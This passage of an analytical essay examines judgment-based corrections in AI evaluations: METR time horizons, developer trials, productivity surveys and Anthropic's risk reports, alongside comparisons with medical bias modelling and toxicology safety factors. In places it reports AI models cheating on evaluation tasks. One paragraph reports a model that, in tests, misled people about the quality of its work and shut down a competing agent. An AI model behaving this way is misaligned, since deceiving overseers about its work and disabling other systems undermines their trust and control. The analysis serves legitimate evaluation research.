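where *L* is the weighted likelihood of the results and *C* was 10. The last term penalises steep curves, so every curve came out slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR raised *C* to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible, and the 50% time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

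Anyone with the data and the intended method could have made the same correction, and it applied to every model whether or not the result was welcome. Decisions about cheating are different because careful reviewers can disagree about what the model could have done without cheating.

The method still involves choices, such as which curve to fit. The same METR analysis found that reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Crediting a model with more successes can also lower its estimate. When the analyst counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve dropped more steeply on long ones.

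Researchers can test some of these choices against data. METR's analyst left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each type of curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the omitted results. A curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best. It would give Opus 4.6 a time horizon of a little over 8 hours instead of 12. Better predictions are a better reason to change a method than a feeling that 12 hours is too high.

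Other uncertainties are harder to resolve this way. Using only the tasks METR has kept private would cut Opus 4.6's time horizon estimate by 40%, to 7h 11m, mainly because the model did very well on a few public research tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them, and METR thought the high scores seemed legitimate. The estimated task lengths are also noisy, and METR's analysis suggests that correcting for this could lower the model's time horizon by 25% to 40%. But the correction is so uncertain that METR advised readers not to rely on those numbers.

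Most of these alternatives lower the recent 50% estimates, but marking every recent time horizon down by a third could count the same problem more than once. The curve with a common steepness at first gave a much lower estimate than the standard curve, but after the correction for noisy task lengths the two were close, at 7h 51m and 7h 38m. Adding the two reductions together would have lowered the estimate too much.

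### The forecast for April 2026

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also made a forecast that can be checked against later measurements. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points, and projected each one forward. It moved the starting date back 60 days to allow for earlier internal use. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13h 25m. METR believed most reasonable versions of this calculation would give a figure below 20 hours, and used 20 hours as a rounder upper bound.

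The forecast contains a large safety margin. Under the rule for weighing unequal errors, the 97.5th percentile is the right figure to report if underestimating is 39 times as bad as overestimating. The 60-day shift is a separate, assumed adjustment. It raises the projection by about 41% if time horizons double every four months, and by about 22% if they double every seven months. METR chose the 60 days before it received any information from OpenAI about it. METR later became more confident in the 20-hour bound because of confidential information, which readers cannot check.

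The OpenAI models that METR measured stayed well below both figures. METR's estimates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released in December and February, were both about six and a half hours. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested two months after the forecast period, had an estimate of 11.3 hours under the standard treatment of cheating.

This comparison understates the forecast, which was made for the old task set. METR found that moving to the new set raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. The same increases would raise the forecast from 13h 25m to between 15 and 21 hours. Undoing the fitting correction would have the opposite effect on the comparison, but it would raise an estimate of six and a half hours to only about eight.

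The forecast therefore seems to have held, but it covered what OpenAI could develop, including unreleased models, and outsiders can check only the models METR measured. This conclusion also depends on how METR scores cheating. If cheating counts as success, GPT-5.6 Sol was far beyond both bounds in June.

Readers could also have mistaken a limit for one company for a limit on the whole industry. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives its estimate as 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. On 8 May, METR published an estimate of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On the new task set, that estimate is already within the range of the converted bound.

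One successful forecast is weak evidence that METR's margins are the right size, because a method whose upper bounds hold only 80% of the time would also usually pass a single test. Over 20 such forecasts, that method would be expected to fail about four times, so a reader could start to tell its bounds from 97.5% ones.

### What reports on single models can establish

Reports on single models are good evidence of how sensitive an estimate is to a scoring decision. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is especially useful because readers can see how each correction changed the estimate and choose a different combination. The report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a decision that changes one model's estimate by about an hour can change another's by hundreds of hours.

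These reports cannot show whether METR's scoring decisions made its estimates more accurate, because nobody knows either model's true time horizon. They also can't be used to derive a standard correction for cheating, because a rule based on the first report would lower the uncorrected estimate by about 30%, while the standard treatment of GPT-5.6 Sol lowered it by more than 95%.

The published estimates also don't cover every model. METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it "can stand behind". In its list of updates up to May 2026, it named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without one. METR says limited capacity is one reason for the gaps. But if heavy cheating or very high scores make an estimate less trustworthy, this policy will tend to exclude the models that are hardest to measure, and a trend based on the rest may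 be misleading. Publishing the unreliable estimates with their intervals, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, reduces this problem.

### METR's evaluations since September 2026

METR's more recent work relies less on a single time horizon. In its preliminary evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) asked whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic while the company was developing the model, and whether using the model would do so now. METR had access to the model for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of how well the model could judge conceptual arguments.

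Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the company's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this. Five tasks can help rule out a dramatic change, but they are too few for a precise estimate. The conclusion also depends on how much of any acceleration an assessor attributes to AI.

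That attribution became important in November, when METR completed a longer study using Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate doubled and AI contributed 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to 1.8 times the earlier rate, just short of doubling it. If the rate rose to 2.5 times the earlier rate, AI alone would have raised it to 2.2 times, more than doubling it. Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 1.7 times, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models.

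METR published its newest general update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The update presented evidence on public models and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

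This result is an indirect check on the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra is newer and stronger, so if its time horizon is around 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol's was probably not 71 hours, and almost certainly not 270. The comparison is imperfect because the new tasks differ from the old ones, and it would be partly circular if METR again counted cheating as failure. Even so, 11.3 hours looks like the most realistic of the three estimates.

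The update also included work that people had to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Counting only the useful evaluations would miss this progress.

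The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work may now be larger than most of the effects of scoring decisions. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, and that time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. METR's use of newcomers' times may account for a factor of up to ten. Even a factor of ten would leave a gap of three to four times, regardless of how METR scored cheating.

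Outsiders can examine some of these judgments much better than others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers who disagree with how METR scored GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can choose another of its four estimates, but they have no way to recalculate the 80% share of Anthropic's acceleration attributed to AI.

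## Correcting trials, surveys and expert estimates by judgment

Medical researchers have a method for recording judgmental adjustments so that readers can recalculate them. Health agencies must often judge a treatment from a few flawed studies. Their reviewers usually leave out the worst studies and take the rest at face value, which in effect assumes that the rest are unbiased. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) kept the weaker studies, estimated the biases in each, and corrected the combined result.

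Their example is anti-D, an injection for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. If such a woman carries a Rhesus-positive baby, she may become sensitised, meaning that her body starts making antibodies that endanger her later babies. In Britain, these women already received anti-D after giving birth, and the question was whether to offer it routinely during pregnancy as well. The researchers had eight usable studies, only one of which was a randomised trial.

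### How assessors correct a medical study

The assessors first define the target question, which here was the effect of two doses of 500 units, at 28 and 34 weeks, on women in Britain. For each study, they then imagine a perfect version with the same kind of patients and the same treatment. Internal bias comes from differences between the real study and its perfect version, and external bias comes from differences between the perfect version and the target question.

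In one of the studies, from a Swedish hospital, 2 of 529 treated women became sensitised, compared with 10 of 645 untreated women. That gives an odds ratio of 0.24, where 1 would mean the injection had no effect. But the hospital began studying the untreated women several years before the treated women, and nobody allowed for other differences between the groups, which creates internal bias. The treated women also received one large dose instead of two smaller ones, which creates external bias.

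For each flaw, an assessor considers what effect it would produce if the treatment did nothing. She marks a range that she thinks is twice as likely to contain the answer as not. *Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative*, a later analysis of the same treatment, gives 0.4 to 0.8 as a possible range for a study whose choice of patients strongly favours the injection. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the range is the estimated bias *μ*, and half its width is the standard deviation *σ*. If the study's own result is *y* (the logarithm of its odds ratio) and its sampling variance is *s*², then

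$$\text{adjusted result} = y - \mu, \qquad \text{adjusted variance} = s^2 + \sigma^2$$

On the logarithmic scale, the midpoint of 0.4 to 0.8 corresponds to a ratio of 0.57. Correcting the Swedish study for this one bias would raise its odds ratio from 0.24 to about 0.42 and widen its 95% interval from 0.05–1.10 to about 0.08–2.3. If a study has several independent biases, the assessor adds up their means and their variances.

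Some biases multiply the treatment's effect instead of adding to it. For example, too weak a dose makes a good treatment look less effective but can't make a useless one look harmful. Turner and colleagues had four assessors estimate both kinds of bias for all eight studies. After all the corrections, the Swedish study's odds ratio rose to 0.37, with an interval from 0.03 to 4.68.

The combined result of the eight studies moved the other way, from 0.28 to 0.25, because some studies had features that diluted the effect. This shift was small compared with the added uncertainty. The variance almost tripled, as if about 60% of the cases of sensitisation had been missing from the data. The injection still appeared to work, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.56.

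AI evaluators rarely add uncertainty in this way. If an evaluator lowers a success rate by ten percentage points because of a flaw in the test but keeps the original error range, she is assuming she knows exactly how much the flaw affected the result.

Turner and colleagues assessed the biases themselves, and they had read the papers, including the results. After their corrections, the eight studies' results varied 61% less, which would be good evidence of skill if they had not known which results were unusual. They recommend judging external biases without seeing a study's results, and internal biases too where possible.

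A quicker method is to give each type of study a fixed weight. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme by Spiegelhalter and Best that gives randomised trials a weight of 1, studies of patient registries 0.5 and series of individual cases 0.2. These weights are assumed, and careful and careless registry studies get the same one. The scheme also only reduces a study's influence, so if all the studies exaggerate a treatment's effect, the combined estimate will too.

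### Opinions compared with measured bias

Researchers can measure the average effect of a flaw by comparing trials that have it with sound trials of the same treatment. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* (Rhodes, Savović and colleagues, 2019) reports that poor randomisation and a lack of blinding (keeping patients and staff from knowing who is getting the treatment) each exaggerate a treatment's effect by about 10% on average. Researchers can check assessors' opinions against such data.

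Turner, Rhodes and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases*, used a statistical model to estimate the bias in each trial in a large collection. From each set of trials on the same question, they picked the two with the highest and lowest estimated bias. Three experts then read summaries of the two trials that left out the results, and judged which trial was more biased.

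The experts called the two trials equally biased 68% of the time. When they judged one more biased, they agreed with the model in 79% of judgments about blinding and 79% of those about whether staff could foresee which group the next patient would join. These figures come from only 24 and 14 judgments, respectively. Agreement was 59% for the method of randomisation and 56% for missing data, little better than the 50% expected by chance.

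The test was hard because the experts judged dozens of pairs from short summaries, mostly in a single day. The model could also be wrong, since nobody knows the true bias of any one trial. But an assessor who usually can't tell the most biased trial from the least biased has little basis for correcting them differently.

Rhodes and colleagues asked 12 assessors to estimate how much flaws in trials had distorted the results. On average, their estimates were close to the data. For trials of a treatment to prevent sepsis in newborn babies, the typical estimate was that flaws had distorted the odds ratio by 10%, compared with 15% according to the data. For trials of antidepressants, the figures were 15% and 19%.

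The assessors agreed much less about individual trials. Only 16% of the variation in their sepsis estimates, and 19% in their antidepressant estimates, came from differences between the trials. The rest came mostly from differences between the assessors. When the assessors could see a chart of how much bias similar trials had shown, the shares that came from differences between the trials rose to between 53% and 81%. This doesn't prove that the estimates became more accurate, because people looking at the same chart will tend to give similar answers.

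The correction method also affected the odds ratio for the sepsis treatment, which was 0.58 uncorrected, 0.67 when corrected using opinion and 0.78 when corrected using data. The difference between the two corrected estimates was larger than the difference between the opinion-based estimate and the uncorrected one.

Experts therefore seem better at estimating the average correction for a type of flaw than at identifying which studies need a larger one. Their estimates are still useful when the same correction is applied to every study. But the medical data come from hundreds of reviews, while AI evaluators have only a few experiments on how much particular flaws distort a test score.

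### Tasks that developers kept out of a trial

METR has run two trials of whether AI makes software developers faster. In the first, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). The developers had overestimated AI's help by about 40 percentage points, so they must have believed it was saving them roughly a fifth of their time.

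The second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI reduced the time taken by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The intervals run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the inconvenience.

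A simple calculation shows why METR could judge the direction of this bias but not its size. Suppose AI saves a share *s* of the time on the tasks that developers submit and a share *x* on those they withhold, and that they withhold a share *w* of all tasks. The average saving across all tasks is then (1 − *w*)*s* + *wx*, so the needed correction is

$$w\,(x - s)$$

The correction is upward whenever AI helps more with the withheld tasks than with the others. METR would need to know *w* and *x* to calculate its size, but the trial measured neither. The 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, not the share of tasks they withheld. The table shows what a measured saving of 4% would become under different invented assumptions.

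| Share of tasks withheld | AI's time saving on those tasks | Average saving on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 5% |
| 10% | 90% | 13% |
| 40% | 70% | 30% |

METR thinks the missing developers and tasks are a minority, which would make the last row unlikely. The remaining range is still wide, and picking a number from it would be guessing.

Even the direction of the correction depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with most. If they compared tasks as badly as they judged AI's average effect in the first trial, the tasks they withheld might be no different from the rest, and no correction would be needed. METR's conclusion is still reasonable, because people can be wrong about an average and right about which cases are above it. A developer who expects AI to save 18 hours on a task has probably noticed a real benefit.

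Other problems in the trial are harder to classify. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and then had trouble saying how long the first task had taken. Some chose kinds of tasks that suit AI, which could make AI look more helpful than it would be with their old mix of work. METR judged these problems less severe than the missing tasks.

METR published the measured results without a numerical correction and said they were probably too low. It also believes developers were getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. Either would reduce the bias, which is better than guessing its size afterwards.

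### Workers' reports of their own productivity

Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, so they avoid the problem of withheld tasks. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

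Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the dashboard isn't worth a week's work. METR thinks value is closer to what matters for AI progress, although it is harder to estimate.

There are at least two ways to correct the reported speeds using the error from the first trial, and they give different results. Working three times as fast means spending 67% less time. Subtracting the 40-point error leaves a saving of 27%, or about 1.4 times the normal speed. Alternatively, the first trial's tasks took about 1.5 times as long as the developers believed, and multiplying everyone's reported time by that ratio gives about twice the normal speed. Turner and colleagues' assessors also had to choose between treating biases as additive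 or multiplicative, and one small trial is not enough to determine which applies here.

The error may also have changed since early 2025, because the tools and their users have changed. METR knows of no other study that compared survey answers with an experiment on the same people, using the same measure. A correction based on a single study of 16 developers should have a very wide error range.

Some respondents may already have corrected their own answers. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively suggests that the staff knew about the first trial and lowered their answers accordingly, which may have made those answers more accurate. If so, applying the first trial's correction to their answers would correct for the same error twice.

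METR tried to check the most extreme claims, which came from seven people who had each given at least two answers of ten times or more. Staff could look at the published work of two of them, and were confident that both had overstated their gains. Staff doubted the claims of two more, and thought that another had greatly increased the quantity of their work but probably not its value. They lacked the information to judge the last two.

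These checks suggest that very high answers are too high, but METR didn't examine the low answers as closely. One of its rules for removing bad data also gave people a penalty point for saying that AI's value to them had fallen over time, but none for saying that it had risen. The rule can't have had much effect, because METR removed only ten people and most of its results were not sensitive to the cut-off.

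The workers' answers to different questions about value were moderately correlated, but that doesn't show the answers were accurate, because they would be correlated even if everyone exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to reply.

Surveys could be more useful for measuring change than for measuring levels. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. If they exaggerated by the same factor for both dates, the increase of about half is more reliable than either estimate. But they gave both answers in 2026, so the 2025 estimate depended on memory. METR wants to survey the same people repeatedly, which would solve that problem.

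A vague question makes any correction harder. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a fourfold productivity figure that Anthropic had reported for one of its models. Taken literally, the figure would mean that AI helped as much as if every employee did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls that very unlikely. If employees meant only that they wrote code four times as fast, their answers might have been accurate, and the mistake would be in how others used them.

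### Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer show that it lacked the ability to automate this work.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five of the 16 participants gave an answer other than the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic then messaged those five directly to clarify what they meant, and wrote in its risk report that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

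Anthropic said the five respondents had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. This is plausible, since the question was complicated and people do misread surveys. Anthropic had also disclosed the five original answers in the model's system card, so readers could see that the final result differed from the first.

But METR (2026), which reviewed the risk report, found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may justify discarding the original answer but not counting it as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people chose the lowest option after the follow-up and one did not answer.

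The follow-up was also one-sided, which biases a result even when each check is fair. Anthropic didn't ask the other 11 employees, some of whom might have been thinking of a *harder* threshold than Anthropic meant, or might have become more optimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic could have reworded the question and sent it to all 16, then published both sets of answers.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) rates Anthropic's follow-up conversations with five employees as a minor issue. METR thought that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed these five hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

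METR was more concerned about the answer options. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance and someone who thought there was a 49% chance would both have chosen the lowest option, so even 16 honest, unprompted answers of "unlikely" would have been compatible with a large risk. If missing this danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act on any chance above 5%, but its survey could not distinguish 5% from 45%. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

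The wording may have encouraged low answers too. Employees read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model required stricter safeguards, and a label above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that employees who had used a model only briefly could judge what it might do with better tools. In METR's own developer trial, developers had badly misjudged AI's effect on work they knew well.

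METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. By the time of the review, METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. Anthropic had also shared private evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report.

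The conclusion was therefore probably right, but that doesn't make the survey a good way to reach it. The months of public use came after Anthropic's decision. They are also better evidence about ordinary customers than about AI companies, which could automate much of their own research without announcing it.

METR also objected that the report had considered the wrong threshold. AI that greatly sped up research could be dangerous even if people still chose the direction of the research and no model could replace an entry-level researcher. A survey about full automation, however accurate, would not have detected such a speedup.

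### METR's later reviews of Anthropic

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic was reporting by August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The company had lowered its confidence in that judgment because its most concrete tests had stopped showing improvement.

METR's investigation of research acceleration at Anthropic, which put progress at about twice its earlier rate, gave outsiders a much closer look than the February survey, which had offered 16 opinions. METR's staff had access to internal records and interviews from 12 August to 29 October, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (uncutnews.ch, 2026), a German republication of the assessment. They could compare training data, computing power, benchmark results and the company's own forecasts.

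Deciding how much of the faster progress was due to AI still required judgment. METR acknowledged that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine the evidence. It also said that Anthropic's redactions made the public rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal.

One reason to give that judgment some weight is that METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The team is therefore less likely to have interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit its expectations. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

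Anthropic's risk reports also rate the risk from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised this rating from "very low" to "low" in August. The reasons included tests in which Claude Mythos 5 had misled people about the quality of its work and shut down a competing AI agent. Anthropic adjusted the rating upward even though these incidents had happened under extreme test conditions.

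thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questioned the method of Anthropic's risk report but affirmed that the risk was low. METR had reached the same kind of verdict on the February report. A doubtful method can still produce the right answer, but it gives readers little reason to trust the answer it produces for the next, more capable model.

### Turning benchmark scores into probabilities of harm

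A capability score doesn't measure how much harm a model will cause, so some researchers ask specialists to estimate the link between the two. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*.

The study's scenario was a criminal group's attack on a large American company, divided into six parts, from the number of such groups to the damage per attack. The study covered one part, the chance that the group creates and installs malware once it has tricked an employee into giving it access. Professional forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25% without AI.

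The specialists considered five Cybench challenges in order of difficulty. For each, they assumed it was the hardest one that the criminals' AI model could solve, and estimated the group's chance of success. They wrote down a first estimate with their reasons, discussed it for five minutes, and then gave a final one. This procedure follows the IDEA protocol, a standard method in which the discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings without forcing people to agree.

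Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest challenges would raise it to 40–65%. The specialists worked in two groups, and the second range is wide largely because the groups disagreed. The table gives averages calculated from their published final answers on the first four challenges.

| Hardest challenge the model can solve | Time taken by the fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
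|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that real attacks are messier than isolated challenges and that few criminals know how to use a model well. If nothing else in the attack changed, the expected damage would be multiplied by 2.3 under Group A's last estimate, but by only 1.3 under Group B's.

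Discussion seems to have widened the disagreement between the groups. On the fourth challenge, Group A's first estimates ranged from 40% to 60%, and its final ones from 55% to 60%. Group B's two members ended with the same figure. But the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. If Murray and colleagues had used only one group, its members' close agreement would have made the estimate look precise.

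The sample was also very small. Eleven specialists accepted the invitation, but some withdrew or left early, and Murray and colleagues removed two, after talking to them, because they had misread the question. This left estimates from only five people for the fourth challenge. Murray and colleagues published the remaining answers in full. Some specialists also assumed that the model could solve a challenge reliably, while others assumed it might take several attempts.

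The procedure may have pushed the estimates up, because the challenges came in order of difficulty and some participants said they had felt inclined to raise their figure each time. Murray and colleagues could test for this by showing the challenges in random order. The 25% starting figure probably pulled the estimates down, since some answers were as close to it as 25.1% and 25.5%.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes SaferAI's later method, in which experts make two rounds of estimates over a longer period, with a discussion between the rounds. For every uncertain quantity in a risk model, they give a best guess and a range at each of five levels of AI capability. This should reduce hasty answers and make the uncertainty clearer, but it is a lot of work. A model with 30 such quantities requires 150 estimates from each expert in each round.

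However carefully assessors adjust an estimate of AI risk, they lack outcomes to check it against. In medicine, researchers could compare assessors' opinions with biases measured across hundreds of reviews. Nobody has a comparable record of how often criminals succeed with and without AI, because failed attacks mostly go unnoticed and successful groups don't reveal their methods. Forecasts of AI benchmark results are easier to check, since forecasters can compare them with the actual results within a year or so.

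The estimates are also no longer hypothetical. The best score on Cybench had reached 82% by the end of 2025, so models can now solve most of the challenges. An assessor can use that score to choose the relevant row of the table, but not to decide whether to believe Group A or Group B.

Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do with and without a model. Such a study could also test the experts if each of them predicted beforehand how much the model would improve participants' success at building harmless test software in an isolated network. A large improvement would be a reason to give more weight to Group A's estimates, and a small one to Group B's.

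## Fixed safety factors in toxicology and AI policy

Toxicologists want to know how much of a chemical people can safely consume every day, but they usually have results only from animals. They start with a dose that didn't harm the animals and divide it by 10, because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10, because some people are more sensitive than others. These adjustments are assumed, since toxicologists use the same two numbers for almost any chemical. Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the FDA proposed the combined factor of 100 in 1954, when there was little data to check it against.

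### From a rat study to a daily limit

The sweetener aspartame is a simple example. Rats ate 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day for two years without apparent harm. The international expert committee on food additives divided that dose by 100 and set a daily limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram. For a person weighing 70 kilograms, the limit is 2,800 milligrams, the amount in roughly 9 to 14 cans of diet drink.

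The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies more safety factors when the evidence is weaker. It may divide by up to another 10 if the animal study was short, if even the lowest dose did harm, or if important studies are missing. An EPA review in 2002 recommended a combined factor of no more than 3,000, and advised against setting a limit at all when the data are so poor that four full factors of 10, or 10,000 in total, would apply.

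Anyone who knows the safety factor can multiply 40 by 100 to recover the measured result of 4,000 in rats, but not the best estimate of the safe human dose. Part of each factor of 10 corrects for bias, because people are more sensitive than rats to many chemicals, and the rest is a safety margin. Readers can't tell from a single number how much of it is correction and how much is margin.

### How well the tens fit the data

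Much of the difference between species comes from body size. Small animals process most chemicals faster, so they tolerate more per kilogram. The European Chemicals Agency's guidance allows for this with a factor of 7 for mice, 4 for rats and 1.4 for dogs, and multiplies by 2.5 for other differences. The combined factors are 17.5 for mice, 10 for rats and 3.5 for dogs. By this reckoning, the traditional factor of 10 is about right for rats, too small for mice and too large for dogs.

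*Distributions of individual susceptibility among humans for toxic effects* (Hattis, Banati and Goble, 1999) examined the other factor of 10 using data on how much people's susceptibility varies. It started from a dose that affects 5% of people and estimated how many would still be affected at a tenth of that dose. For a typical chemical, slightly under 1 in 10,000 would be. For chemicals to which people's reactions vary unusually widely, a few in 1,000 would be. The factor therefore protects most people, but the share still affected differs more than tenfold between chemicals.

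Where toxicologists have better data, they can replace part of a default. The usual method splits each factor of 10 into one part for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and another for how strongly the tissues react. The EPA had measurements of how quickly the kidneys of pregnant rats and pregnant women remove boron. In 2004 it used 3.3 for the difference between the species and 2 for the variation among women, and kept the default of about 3.2 for each of the two parts it had no data on. The total came to 66 instead of 100, a small change for a good deal of research, but one the EPA could defend with measurements.

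The World Health Organization's guidance on uncertainty in hazard characterization (2014, revised 2018) goes further and replaces each factor with a probability distribution. It also explicitly defines its target as the dose at which a stated share of people would suffer a stated effect, with a stated degree of confidence. The table applies the guidance's default distributions to a long-term rat study, with the aim of protecting 99% of people, and leaves out any error in the rat dose itself.

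| Source of difference | Best estimate of the factor | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Body size, rat to human | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Other differences between species | 1 | 3 |
| Typical person to the most sensitive 1% | 9.7 | 42 |
| All three combined | 44 | about 275 |

The traditional safety factor of 100 is more than twice the best estimate, but it gives only about 77% confidence that 99% of people are safe. Under the cost rule, that level of confidence suits someone who thinks setting the limit too high is about three times as bad as setting it too low. Someone who thinks it is 19 times as bad should divide by 275 instead. Nobody chose 100 on these grounds, but the distribution shows what weighting of the two errors it implies.

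### The argument over compounded caution

Multiplying the three 95th percentiles in the table gives about 690, two and a half times the factor that 95% confidence requires. Nichols and Zeckhauser objected to cautious risk assessment in 1986 partly because it stacks margins in this way. Their larger complaint was that caution distorts the choice between risks, because the least understood risk gets the largest margin. In an invented example, one chemical probably kills 10 people a year and could kill 20, while another probably kills one and could kill 100. An agency that ranks them by the cautious figures will deal with the second chemical first, and will probably save fewer lives.

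This objection is strongest when an agency must choose how to spend a fixed budget. It matters less for a food additive that has cheap substitutes, where setting the limit too low does little harm. It also assumes that the defaults are cautious. The factor of 100 may not be cautious for an effect seen in mice, or for a chemical to which people react very differently.

Fixed factors also have advantages unrelated to accuracy. They are quick to apply, which matters for the thousands of chemicals that nobody will ever study closely. Companies can predict them before paying for a study. They are also hard to bargain over, since a manufacturer who wants a smaller factor has to provide data, not just a favourable expert opinion. Since 1996, for example, American pesticide law has added a further factor of 10 to protect children, and the EPA may use a different one only if reliable data show that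 it would be safe.

An AI assessor under pressure to release a model could use a rule of this kind. But defaults work acceptably in toxicology because researchers have compared them with measurements on many chemicals, and AI evaluators have no comparable record.

### The margin required by the EU Code

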